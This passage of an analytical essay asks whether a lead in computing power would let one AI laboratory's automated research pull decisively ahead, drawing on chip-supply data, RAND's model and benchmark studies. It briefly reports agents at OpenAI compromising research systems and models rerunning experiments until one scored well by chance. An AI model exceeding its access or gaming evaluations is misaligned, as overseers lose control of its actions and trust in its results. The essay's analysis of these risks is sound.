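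Elon Musk's planned chip factory, Terafab, is an attempt to get around this limit. Musk also controls SpaceXAI, so a successful Terafab could give that developer its own chip supply. But in October TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, and Wei said TSMC would have to operate any factory it shared.

Automated research could also improve chips. A laboratory that buys its chips from Nvidia would gain little on its rivals, because Nvidia could sell the better chip to all of them. Google designs its own chips and could keep a better design for itself, though TSMC would still have to make it. Forethought expects that power would spread from the laboratories to companies throughout the chip supply chain if progress came to depend on better chips as well as better software.

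### The total and the share

A limited, shared supply of chips does not by itself prevent one laboratory from widening its lead, because it caps the total and not each laboratory's share. Two laboratories could divide a fixed number of chips 55 to 45 or 90 to 10.

The leading laboratories can also grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they began at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the world's stock also quadrupled every year. Epoch AI calculates that this would require spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this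 feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Until then, a small difference in growth rates can greatly change the compute ratio. If the leader in the running example quadruples its chips every year while the follower triples its own, the ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.6 after one year and 2.8 after three. If the growth rates are swapped, the follower catches up in less than eight months.

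The compute ratio changes more easily when the total supply grows fast, because new chips soon outnumber old ones. The two laboratories start with 2.2 million H100-equivalents between them, of which the leader holds about 55 percent. If their combined stock quadruples in a year and the leader gets 60 percent of the new chips, the ratio rises to 1.42. If the combined stock grows by only a fifth, the same 60 percent raises the ratio to 1.24. A shortage of new chips therefore tends to preserve the existing ratio.

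The exception is when one laboratory takes over chips its rival already has. If the leader rents 100,000 H100-equivalents from a third company, the ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.3. If it rents them from the follower, the ratio rises to 1.44, because the follower also loses those chips.

### How a leader can gain share

Better software helps a laboratory outbid its rivals for chips. If its AI does 10 percent more useful work on each chip, and it can sell that work at the same price, it can afford to pay about 10 percent more for the chip. Renting chips that are already running is the fastest way to turn a research lead into a larger compute lead, because the laboratory doesn't have to wait for a new factory.

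Anthropic's growth in 2026 shows how quickly a company with rising revenue can secure more compute. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. In April it signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of data-center capacity, which will take years to deliver in full, and began renting from the cloud company CoreWeave. It then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site from the company now called SpaceXAI. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic could pay up to $15 billion a year for the SpaceXAI capacity, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

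The Colossus deal moved chips from one frontier developer, SpaceXAI, to another, Anthropic. Anthropic had an estimated 1.9 times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. Transferring 300,000 H100-equivalents would raise that ratio to 4.7, although SpaceXAI has also been expanding its second site, with a target of about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Second Thoughts attributes the deal to SpaceXAI's weak position in AI, which left it unable to use the data center.

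But OpenAI had about 1.5 times as many H100-equivalents as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, updated in November, shows Anthropic's spending on compute growing fourfold a year, faster than OpenAI's. Revenue goes to the developer whose products customers want most, which need not be the one with the most chips. Success does help a developer buy more chips, but in this case it was shrinking OpenAI's compute lead over Anthropic.

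Long contracts, by contrast, protect whoever signed first. OpenAI made very large commitments to data centers before the shortage, and Second Thoughts cites an estimate that it has twice as much future capacity under contract as Anthropic. OpenAI also planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Further up the supply chain, TSMC plans capacity with its customers at least two to three years ahead, according to a company statement on SemiWiki. If a laboratory takes the lead in research in 2027, others will therefore have already reserved many of the chips due that year. The new leader can buy what remains or persuade someone to give up a reservation.

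The companies that own most AI chips have reasons to rent them to more than one laboratory. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. A cloud company that rented all its chips to one laboratory would depend on a single powerful customer, so most of them rent to several. Amazon, long one of Anthropic's main suppliers, signed a deal with OpenAI in February. Google rents chips to Anthropic even though this leaves fewer for Google DeepMind.

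TSMC's capacity also moves between chip designers. Nvidia and Apple still take the largest part of it, but Amazon recently gained more 3nm capacity for its own AI chips, which Anthropic uses in large numbers. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of packaging to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). These shifts can change which laboratory gets more chips without changing the total.

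A leader that buys more chips to extend its lead also drives up their price. The cost of renting an AI chip by the hour rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes similar pressure on packaging. Part of what a leader earns from better AI therefore goes to its suppliers. The extra chips also bring diminishing returns. If λ is one half, raising the compute ratio from 1.2 to 1.4 makes the leader's research only 8 percent faster.

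### The lag when compute grows

Even if the leader gains no share at all, growth in the total supply affects how far behind the follower falls. With fixed compute, the follower trails by 8.7 percent of the time since the start, so its lag increases forever. Suppose instead that both laboratories' compute grows at the same steady rate and the ratio stays at c. The lag still increases at first, but it approaches a limit:

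limit of the lag = doubling time of compute × log₂(c)

This is the time the follower needs to grow its own stock of chips by the factor c. It can then do research as fast as the leader could at the start of that period. Because compute keeps growing, recent research soon outweighs all earlier research, and the leader's small early lead stops mattering. The exponent λ affects how quickly the lag approaches its limit but not the limit itself.

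If compute doubles every six months, the limit is 1.6 months for a ratio of 1.2 and six months for a ratio of 2. The table gives the lag for other growth rates, assuming λ is one half and there is no copying.

| Compute doubles every | Lag after 1 year, c = 1.2 | After 3 years, c = 1.2 | Limit, c = 1.2 | Limit, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.8 months | 1.4 months | 1.6 months | 6 months |
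| 12 months | 0.9 months | 2.0 months | 3.2 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 1.0 months | 2.5 months | 6.3 months | 24 months |
| Never | 1.0 months | 3.1 months | None | None |

The growth rate makes little difference in the first year but a large difference later. If compute doubled every six months, the laboratories kept their compute ratios from the end of 2025, and nothing else separated them, Anthropic's lag behind OpenAI would be limited to about three months and SpaceXAI's to about nine.

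If supply stalls, the lag starts to climb again. Suppose compute doubles every six months for two years and then stops growing. The follower is 1.2 months behind when growth stops, 2.2 months behind one year after that, and 4.3 months behind three years after. A ceiling on total supply therefore makes the compute ratio harder to change, but it also means the lag keeps growing even if the ratio stays constant.

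Growing compute limits the lag but can widen the capability gap, because it speeds up both laboratories. For example, when r is 1 and the follower's software initially doubles once a year, fixed compute leaves the follower 3.1 months behind after three years, and the leader's software is 1.22 times as good. If compute instead doubles every six months, the follower is only 1.4 months behind after three years, but the leader's software is 1.95 times as good, because progress is eight times as fast by then. When r is below 1, the ratio of their software levels off at the same value as with fixed compute, but sooner.

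### Starting late

A laboratory that begins automated research late gets a related benefit from growing compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows that it can repeat an earlier laboratory's progress with a smaller share of its chips:

share needed = usual share ÷ growth in compute during the delay

If compute doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year. A laboratory that starts a year late then needs only an eighth of its compute to do what a laboratory that started on time did with half of its own. It reaches every milestone a year after the other laboratory, and can use the remaining seven eighths of its compute for other work.

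The follower in the running example has fewer chips, so it needs 15 percent of its compute to stay a year behind the leader. It needs 42 percent to stay three months behind and 50 percent to stay 1.6 months behind, which is the limit in the table. It could therefore accept a longer lag, use the freed chips to serve more customers, and spend the revenue competing for new chips.

A late starter can also put its usual half into research and make up some of the lost time. In Gan's 18-month scenario, a laboratory with equal compute that started a year late would take just over 11 months and finish about five months behind rather than 12. Crossing the automation threshold first is therefore worth less when compute is growing quickly. If compute stopped growing, the late starter would stay a full year behind.

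These results hold only if the follower keeps receiving its share of new chips. A leader could prevent that by using its head start to win more customers and then buying the chips the follower was counting on.

### RAND's model of compounding leads

Sytsma (2026) models this possibility in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organization RAND. The model covers two economic blocs or countries and examines when an early lead in AI fades and when it reinforces itself through technology, use and investment. Sytsma defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a situation in which the gap keeps widening by itself and the follower has no feasible way to close it in time to matter.

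It follows three gaps between them. The technology gap, T, measures how good their AI is. The deployment gap, D, measures how widely each economy uses AI. The hardware gap, H, measures the capacity to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means that they are equal and 0.18 means that the leader is 20 percent ahead. Many of Sytsma's symbols already have other meanings here, so the equations below use new letters:

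dT/dt = head start + f_T × T + p × min(D, H)

dD/dt = head start + f_D × D + q × T − b × max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = head start + f_H × H + v × Y

The head start is a temporary outside advantage, with a separate value in each equation. It lasts from three months to two years and then fades. The terms f_T, f_D and f_H describe how each gap feeds back on itself. If f_T is negative, the technology gap shrinks as the follower learns and imitates. If f_T is positive, better technology helps the leader improve it further, as in an intelligence explosion.

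The other terms link the gaps. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it more widely, at strength p, but only as far as it has the hardware to run the AI. Better technology leads to wider use, at strength q. If use outgrows the hardware, the bottleneck b slows that use. The leader also spends part of its extra income, Y, on hardware, at strength v.

The gaps can grow without an intelligence explosion in two ways. The first is a *development flywheel*, in which use improves the technology and better technology increases use. When hardware is plentiful, the flywheel outruns the forces that close the gaps if

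p × q > f_T × f_D

For example, if f_T and f_D are both −0.2, each gap would shrink by almost a fifth a year on its own. The right side is then 0.04, so the flywheel more than offsets this shrinkage if p and q are both above 0.2.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can instead pull ahead by reinvesting. Its higher income buys hardware, the hardware lets it use more AI, and the experience improves its technology and raises its income again. If capital moves quickly, the gaps grow when

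p × v > f_T × (f_H + v)

With f_T and f_H at −0.2 and v at 0.1, this requires p to be above 0.2. The threshold rises to 0.6 if v is 0.05, and to 1.8 if v is 0.02, which is outside the range Sytsma considers. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much of its extra income the leader puts into hardware. Sytsma's range for v corresponds to spending between 0.3 and 10 percent of national income on AI infrastructure, and the upper end resembles a wartime effort. In this model, a hardware shortage can protect the side that can afford to buy more hardware, so it does not necessarily keep the two sides level.

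### The simulations

Nobody knows the values of most of these terms, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. The model was run 4,000 times, 500 times for each combination of four head-start lengths and two speeds at which capital adjusts. Each run covered 20 years. The table shows the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Capital adjusts | Gaps close | Gaps widen, but less than 100-fold in income | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
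|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

The length of the head start has little effect on whether the gaps eventually close, because the feedback terms alone determine whether a gap in the model shrinks or grows. A longer head start only makes the initial gap larger. The middle column also includes much milder outcomes than "widen" suggests. In those runs, the leader's income was on average about 30 percent higher than the follower's after 20 years.

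Self-reinforcing technology (a positive f_T) accounted for 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, or 96 percent. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the development flywheel drove the other two. The flywheel usually ran short of hardware before the gap grew that large, and reinvestment then took over.

Sytsma also tested whether outside action could stop the gap from widening once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The stronger of two policies restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its investment in hardware. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing technology but in only 6 percent of the runs with it.

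Much of this result depends on the ranges Sytsma chose. The values of f_T were drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5 percent of the runs had a positive f_T. Those runs were bound to diverge, because nothing in the model can bring the technology gap back down. About 78 percent of them reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. If the range had stopped at 0.10, only about a quarter of the runs would have had a positive f_T, and the overall share of hundredfold gaps would probably have been below a quarter instead of about half.

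The upper limit of 0.50 has a weak basis. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that AI software doubles about every six months and assumes that automation quadruples this pace. He then assumes that half of software progress counts toward the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after copying. These steps give the rate at which the gap would grow if only the leader had automated research. But the model multiplies that rate by the size of the existing gap, which is a different and much stronger kind of feedback once the gap is large.

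In the growth law for two laboratories, the feedback equivalent to f_T is the growth rate of software multiplied by αλ(1 − 1/r), so it is positive only if r is above 1. Software that doubles every six months grows at a rate of about 1.39 a year. If r is 2, the feedback is then about 0.17 a year when α and λ are both one half, and about 0.69 when both are 1. Choosing a range for f_T that is 62.5 percent positive therefore comes close to assuming that r is more likely than not to be above 1, but the evidence on research returns has not settled whether it is.

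The lower limit on f_T, −0.30, also matters because it rules out fast copying. At that value, the technology gap takes more than two years to halve. Sytsma based the limit on how quickly ordinary research and development loses its value. In Gan's model of copying, the follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, which corresponds to an f_T of about −1.3. Nobody has measured that figure either, but with f_T at that level, f_H at −0.2 and v at 0.1, reinvestment could no longer widen the gaps even if p were at its maximum.

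Sytsma presents the simulations as a map of possible outcomes, not a forecast, and points out that the gap's unlimited growth depends on the model being linear. If the follower caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap would level off at a very large but finite size.

### From blocs to laboratories

Two countries can differ in hardware far more than two leading laboratories do, so a ratio of 1.2 between blocs would be close to equal. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

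Laboratories in the same country also learn from each other faster than rival blocs do, which makes f_T more negative. They don't depend only on their own income, since investors can fund a follower that has little revenue but good prospects. They also buy chips from a common supply, which the RAND model leaves out. Its hardware equation lets the leader's advantage grow with the leader's income, regardless of how many chips the world's factories can produce.

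However, reinvestment could work faster between laboratories than between countries. A country's income changes by a few percent a year, while Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in a quarter. Laboratories also sell to the same customers, who can switch to a better product within days. If a small lead in quality won most of the market, the leader could buy a much larger share of new chips within a year or two, whether or not r is above 1.

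So the loop depends on how far behind a laboratory can be and still keep its customers. Second Thoughts estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about eight months in practice and says that this is enough to make a product uncompetitive. If compute doubles every six months, an eight-month lag requires the leader to have about 2.5 times as much compute as the follower. The follower in the running example would never be more than 1.6 months behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have overtaken each other at roughly that interval, and both have kept growing. But customers notice the difference in quality, and if automation made AI progress five times as fast, a lag of 1.6 months would put the follower's products as far behind as an eight-month lag does now.

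## What compute leads have been worth up to late 2026

No laboratory has crossed the automation threshold, so the evidence on the value of a compute lead comes from companies where people still direct the research. Very large differences in compute between these companies usually show in the quality of their models. The effect of a small difference, such as a fifth more chips, is hard to detect because laboratories also differ in other ways that matter more.

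### Compute, methods and benchmark scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of compute and methods. They estimated the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compared it with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They explain each score by the model's training compute, release date and developer. The release date captures progress that all developers share, and the developer's effect is its "secret sauce", meaning methods that get better results than other developers do from the same compute. They attribute the remaining variation to the individual model.

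Across all 809 models, compute explained about a third of the differences in scores, developers' own methods explained about 14 percent, and factors specific to the individual model explained almost half. Compute mattered much more at the frontier. The best model in the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last. Compute accounted for 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. The training compute of the best models rose nearly 5,000-fold, while progress shared by all developers was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute over about the same time. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

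But compute explains so much at the frontier mainly because it grew so much. By their estimate, a model that scores 50 percent would score about 69 percent with ten times the training compute, but only 51.6 percent with 20 percent more. Shared progress alone produced a similar 1.6-point gain roughly every two months.

Differences in method are often much larger than 20 percent. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles, even among models from the same developer. The largest difference between developers was 61-fold, but that was between Microsoft and a group of small developers, not between frontier laboratories. DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as the same group. Some of these advantages may also depend on compute missing from the data, because a developer's estimated efficiency includes the benefit of using a larger model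 to help train a smaller one.

The study counts only the compute that trained each model. If a laboratory uses extra compute for experiments and finds a better training method, the study attributes the benefit to secret sauce, or to shared progress once others copy the method. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, so the study could miss much of what a compute lead is worth. It would miss even more past the automation threshold, when a laboratory's chips would also run the AI systems doing the research.

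### Catching up on leaderboards

Competition can also bring developers' scores closer together. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a model in which developers divide their investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics, aiming to beat rivals' LLMs as often as possible. If each further investment in a capability brings a smaller gain, a developer that is behind in mathematics improves more there from the same investment than the leader does. Performance at the top can then converge, even if each developer keeps its own strengths.

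Developers improved more in the categories where they lagged, the frontier grew more crowded, and customers spread their use across a wider range of models. These findings come from data from LM Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models.

Random error can produce some of this pattern. If a model's score in one category is too low by chance, the developer's next model will probably appear to improve there. Votes can also converge when abilities don't, because people may be unable to tell which of two very good answers is better. The finding is therefore better evidence about competition for customers than about how far one laboratory's research lags behind another's.

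Today's crowded leaderboard is also consistent with the growth law for automated research, under which diminishing returns can limit the gap but never close it. The crowding therefore does not show that a lead in automated research would disappear.

### How many months apart

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so a lead in points can be converted into months. Epoch AI found that after OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score rose by about 14 points per year. At that rate, one point is a little less than a month of progress.

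Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The five-point lead equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate, or about two months if the frontier now moves twice as fast. Eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

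Leads have been short before. Google DeepMind took the record with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI took it back with o3 just over two weeks later. Companies finish models at different times, so the one with the most recent release often appears to be ahead. A fair comparison would average the lag over many releases.

The index is also too imprecise to detect the lag in the running example. With compute doubling every six months, the follower never falls more than 1.6 months behind, which is about two points on the index. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for o3 is more than three points wide, from 145.3 to 148.5. A tie on the index therefore doesn't rule out the full effect of a compute ratio of 1.2.

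### How Anthropic passed OpenAI with fewer chips

OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, so its lead should be easier to detect. If compute were the only difference, Anthropic would be up to about three and a half months behind, or about four points on the index. Yet Second Thoughts describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered.

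The newsletter attributes this mainly to focus. OpenAI was working on video, wearable devices, advertising, shopping agents and a social network. Anthropic concentrated on its models and Claude Code, a coding agent that became a large source of revenue and a tool for its own research. Google had at least as much compute as Anthropic by most estimates, but didn't keep up. According to Second Thoughts, engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude to Google's own tools, and several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch.

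A shortage of chips then began to hurt Anthropic. Customers were using more coding agents, which can work for minutes or hours on a single request, and demand grew faster than the company's compute. Anthropic had frequent outages and tightened its usage limits. Its attempts to free up compute accidentally made Claude Code worse at least three times, and one of these problems took over a month to fix. Meanwhile, OpenAI improved its coding agent, Codex, and released GPT-5.5, which many people considered as good as Claude Opus 4.7. By the middle of 2026, Second Thoughts could not tell which company was ahead and expected them to keep overtaking each other.

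The shortage hurt customers, but it may not have slowed Anthropic's research. The company probably spent less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, so it seems to have protected research. It then used its rising revenue to rent more chips.

In this case, better decisions about what to work on mattered more than a 1.5-fold lead in compute. If every laboratory had AI systems that made those decisions about equally well, this advantage would shrink and chips would matter more. But laboratories train their own systems, and one laboratory's might have much better judgment than another's. Good judgment would then matter even more, because the better system could direct thousands of projects at once.

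### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measurements of how much of their research work AI has taken over. The table shows some of the measurements Anthropic published in June.

| Measure | Earlier | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new production code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80% |
| Code each engineer adds per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8 |
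| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, six months before | 76% |
| Speed-up Claude achieves on a small training program | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times |
| Claude's next step beats a researcher's misstep | 51%, November 2025 | 64% |

The fourth row comes from a test in which Claude has to make a small model's training code run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that frontier training would speed up by far less than 52 times.

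The last row tests judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what to do next without showing it what happened afterward. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged which choice was better. This comparison favors Claude because the researcher had made a poor choice each time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion beat the researcher's choice only about 20 percent of the time.

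Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each team's score was the share of a performance gap that it closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

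OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similar changes. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

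People were still directing much of the agents' work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

### Tests of whole research projects

AI performs less impressively in independent tests when it has to choose its own direction. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which two frontier models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new training method. The test compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing that method.

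Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye reduced the figure to 15 percent after accounting for the extra time, and most of the idea seemed to come from existing methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. A laboratory would have to check such work carefully, which would take up some of the time saved by automation.

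Newer models did not solve the problem either, even though their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments. These models therefore had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as inventing a new one. But the test covers a single discovery, and Owen and Bye say that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

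METR found a similar contrast between tasks with checkable answers and tasks that require judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of software tasks that AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. On their new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models can complete work that takes skilled people up to 27 hours. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

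A laboratory with more chips can already use them to have AI make thousands of attempts at a problem if a computer can check the answers. More attempts help less if nobody can reliably tell which one is best. A compute lead would therefore help first with work such as making training code faster, and later with choosing research directions.

### Why more code does not mean equally fast progress

Anthropic's engineers add eight times as much code as they did in 2024, but this does not mean that its research is eight times as fast. More code is not always more useful work, and AI also does jobs that people would otherwise have skipped. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes greatly reduced one kind of error, but they did not save Anthropic four years of research, because the company would probably never have assigned the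 work to anyone.

Work that AI does not speed up also limits the total gain. If a researcher spends half of each week coding and AI makes coding eight times as fast, the week's work takes about 56 percent as long, so the researcher is only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. It has already affected Anthropic, where people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it, so review became a new bottleneck.

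Experiments are another limit. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its compute had also grown a lot, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from AI assistance. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the amount of code and number of experiments.

Researchers' own estimates of their productivity are an unreliable substitute. In March, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic researchers estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of the company's staff and criticized its framing, small sample and coarse questions. People also find it hard to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI.

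METR's fall assessment of Anthropic measured the models' progress more directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

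Doubling overall progress takes much more than twice the labor, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. A model's capability depends on software and training compute. If each normally supplies half of the growth and AI speeds up only software, software has to improve three times as fast to double overall growth. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labor and experiments matter equally to software progress, this takes four to nine times as much labor, the square of those figures. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the necessary increase is now about tenfold.

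Anthropic staff informally estimate it at about twelvefold, which fits Cotra's estimate but has the same weaknesses as the earlier surveys. METR's July guess of about 3.5 times is close to the fourfold increase that Cotra's rule gives for doubling software progress alone. Cotra's figure is higher mostly because it also accounts for ideas becoming harder to find and for the growth in training compute that AI did not speed up.

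### What a doubled pace shows about feedback

Tom Davidson of Forethought breaks the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI provides more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He concludes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the first step is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate improvement in AI provided a great deal of extra labor.

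He learned less about the second step. If Anthropic's pace has doubled mainly because of extra labor, then the very low ceilings some economists have proposed are wrong, but a fivefold or tenfold ceiling would still fit the evidence. Progress may also depend on methods that work only in ever larger models, and would then slow if training compute stopped growing. On the third step, some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which made AI easier to improve for a given amount of effort. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the faster progress has more reason to think research effort has become more productive.

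Davidson therefore revised his views substantially toward early automation and more moderately toward an intelligence explosion afterward. The first revision brings forward the expected date when a lab with more chips than a rival also has more AI researchers, but only the second affects the estimate of how much the gap between the two labs would then grow.

### Whether gaps have begun to widen

The gap between the two leading labs has not clearly widened as automation has increased. OpenAI had more compute throughout, but Anthropic caught up and for a time moved ahead. The gap between these two and everyone else may be growing. Second Thoughts suggested in mid-2026 that Chinese developers might be falling further behind, but gave no measurement.

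A tie between the leaders is weak evidence against compounding, because the expected effect is still small. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic had both automated their research a year ago, starting from an equal position, and OpenAI had kept 1.5 times as much compute. With compute doubling every six months and λ at one half, OpenAI would now be about 1.7 months ahead. That is about two points on the index at the old rate of progress, and fewer than four if progress has doubled in speed. Both companies have automated only part of their research, so the expected effect is even smaller.

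Several other changes could hide an effect of this size. Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than OpenAI's, so the ratio of OpenAI's compute to Anthropic's has probably fallen. Each company can copy what the other discovers. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for about two weeks in the summer, after its agents compromised its research systems. A follower with a sixth less compute would fall behind by about the same amount in its first six months.

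METR's estimate of the acceleration is lower when it includes other developers' models. That could mean Anthropic is pulling away, but METR offers two other explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Some of Anthropic's growth was also catching up, since the first four reasoning models to hold the record on Epoch AI's index all came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

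Benchmarks may also make the acceleration look more general than it is. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted and where computers can easily check the answers. Two laboratories could therefore score equally well on these tests while one was moving ahead in research judgment.

Outsiders might also be unable to see a growing gap. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, when the company announced Claude Mythos, and that its pace changed little before or after. The steadier acceleration appears only when models that Anthropic had not released are included. The comparison leaves out rivals' unreleased models, so nobody outside the companies can tell how far apart their best systems are.

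## When a gap becomes decisive

The last premise of the argument for compounding is that the gap grows large enough for the leader to prevail over every rival. A gap could widen for years without reaching that point. In the running example, the follower is only weeks behind, so whether its lag matters depends on what the leader can achieve in those weeks.

### More than market leadership

The term *decisive strategic advantage* comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Davidson, quotes his definition of it as technological and other advantages sufficient to enable the holder "to achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns what the holder could do, so a company or government might have such an advantage and choose not to use it.

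Leading a market gives a company much less power than this. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, but it depends on its own suppliers, and governments can tax it, regulate it or take it over. The developer of the best AI model is in a similar position. Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, that AI systems could together outproduce humanity without giving their developer this kind of power, because different customers might control different copies. RAND's decisive economic advantage is also a weaker condition, since a country can fall permanently behind in income and still be able to defend itself.

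A temporary lead can also fail to be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not dominate the world. Readers of Grace's discussion disagreed about whether it could have. One thought it could have by bombing Soviet cities while it built more weapons. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. It is even harder to predict how large a gap in AI would be decisive, because nobody knows what weapons and defenses AI will make possible.

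### How much progress fits into a lag

When AI progress speeds up, a delay of the same length leaves the follower further behind. If both laboratories' compute doubles every six months, the follower in the running example never trails by more than 1.6 months. At ten times the earlier pace, 1.6 months would bring as much progress as 16 months did before. Effective compute for AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year, so 16 months of progress at that rate is equivalent to increasing effective compute about 20-fold.

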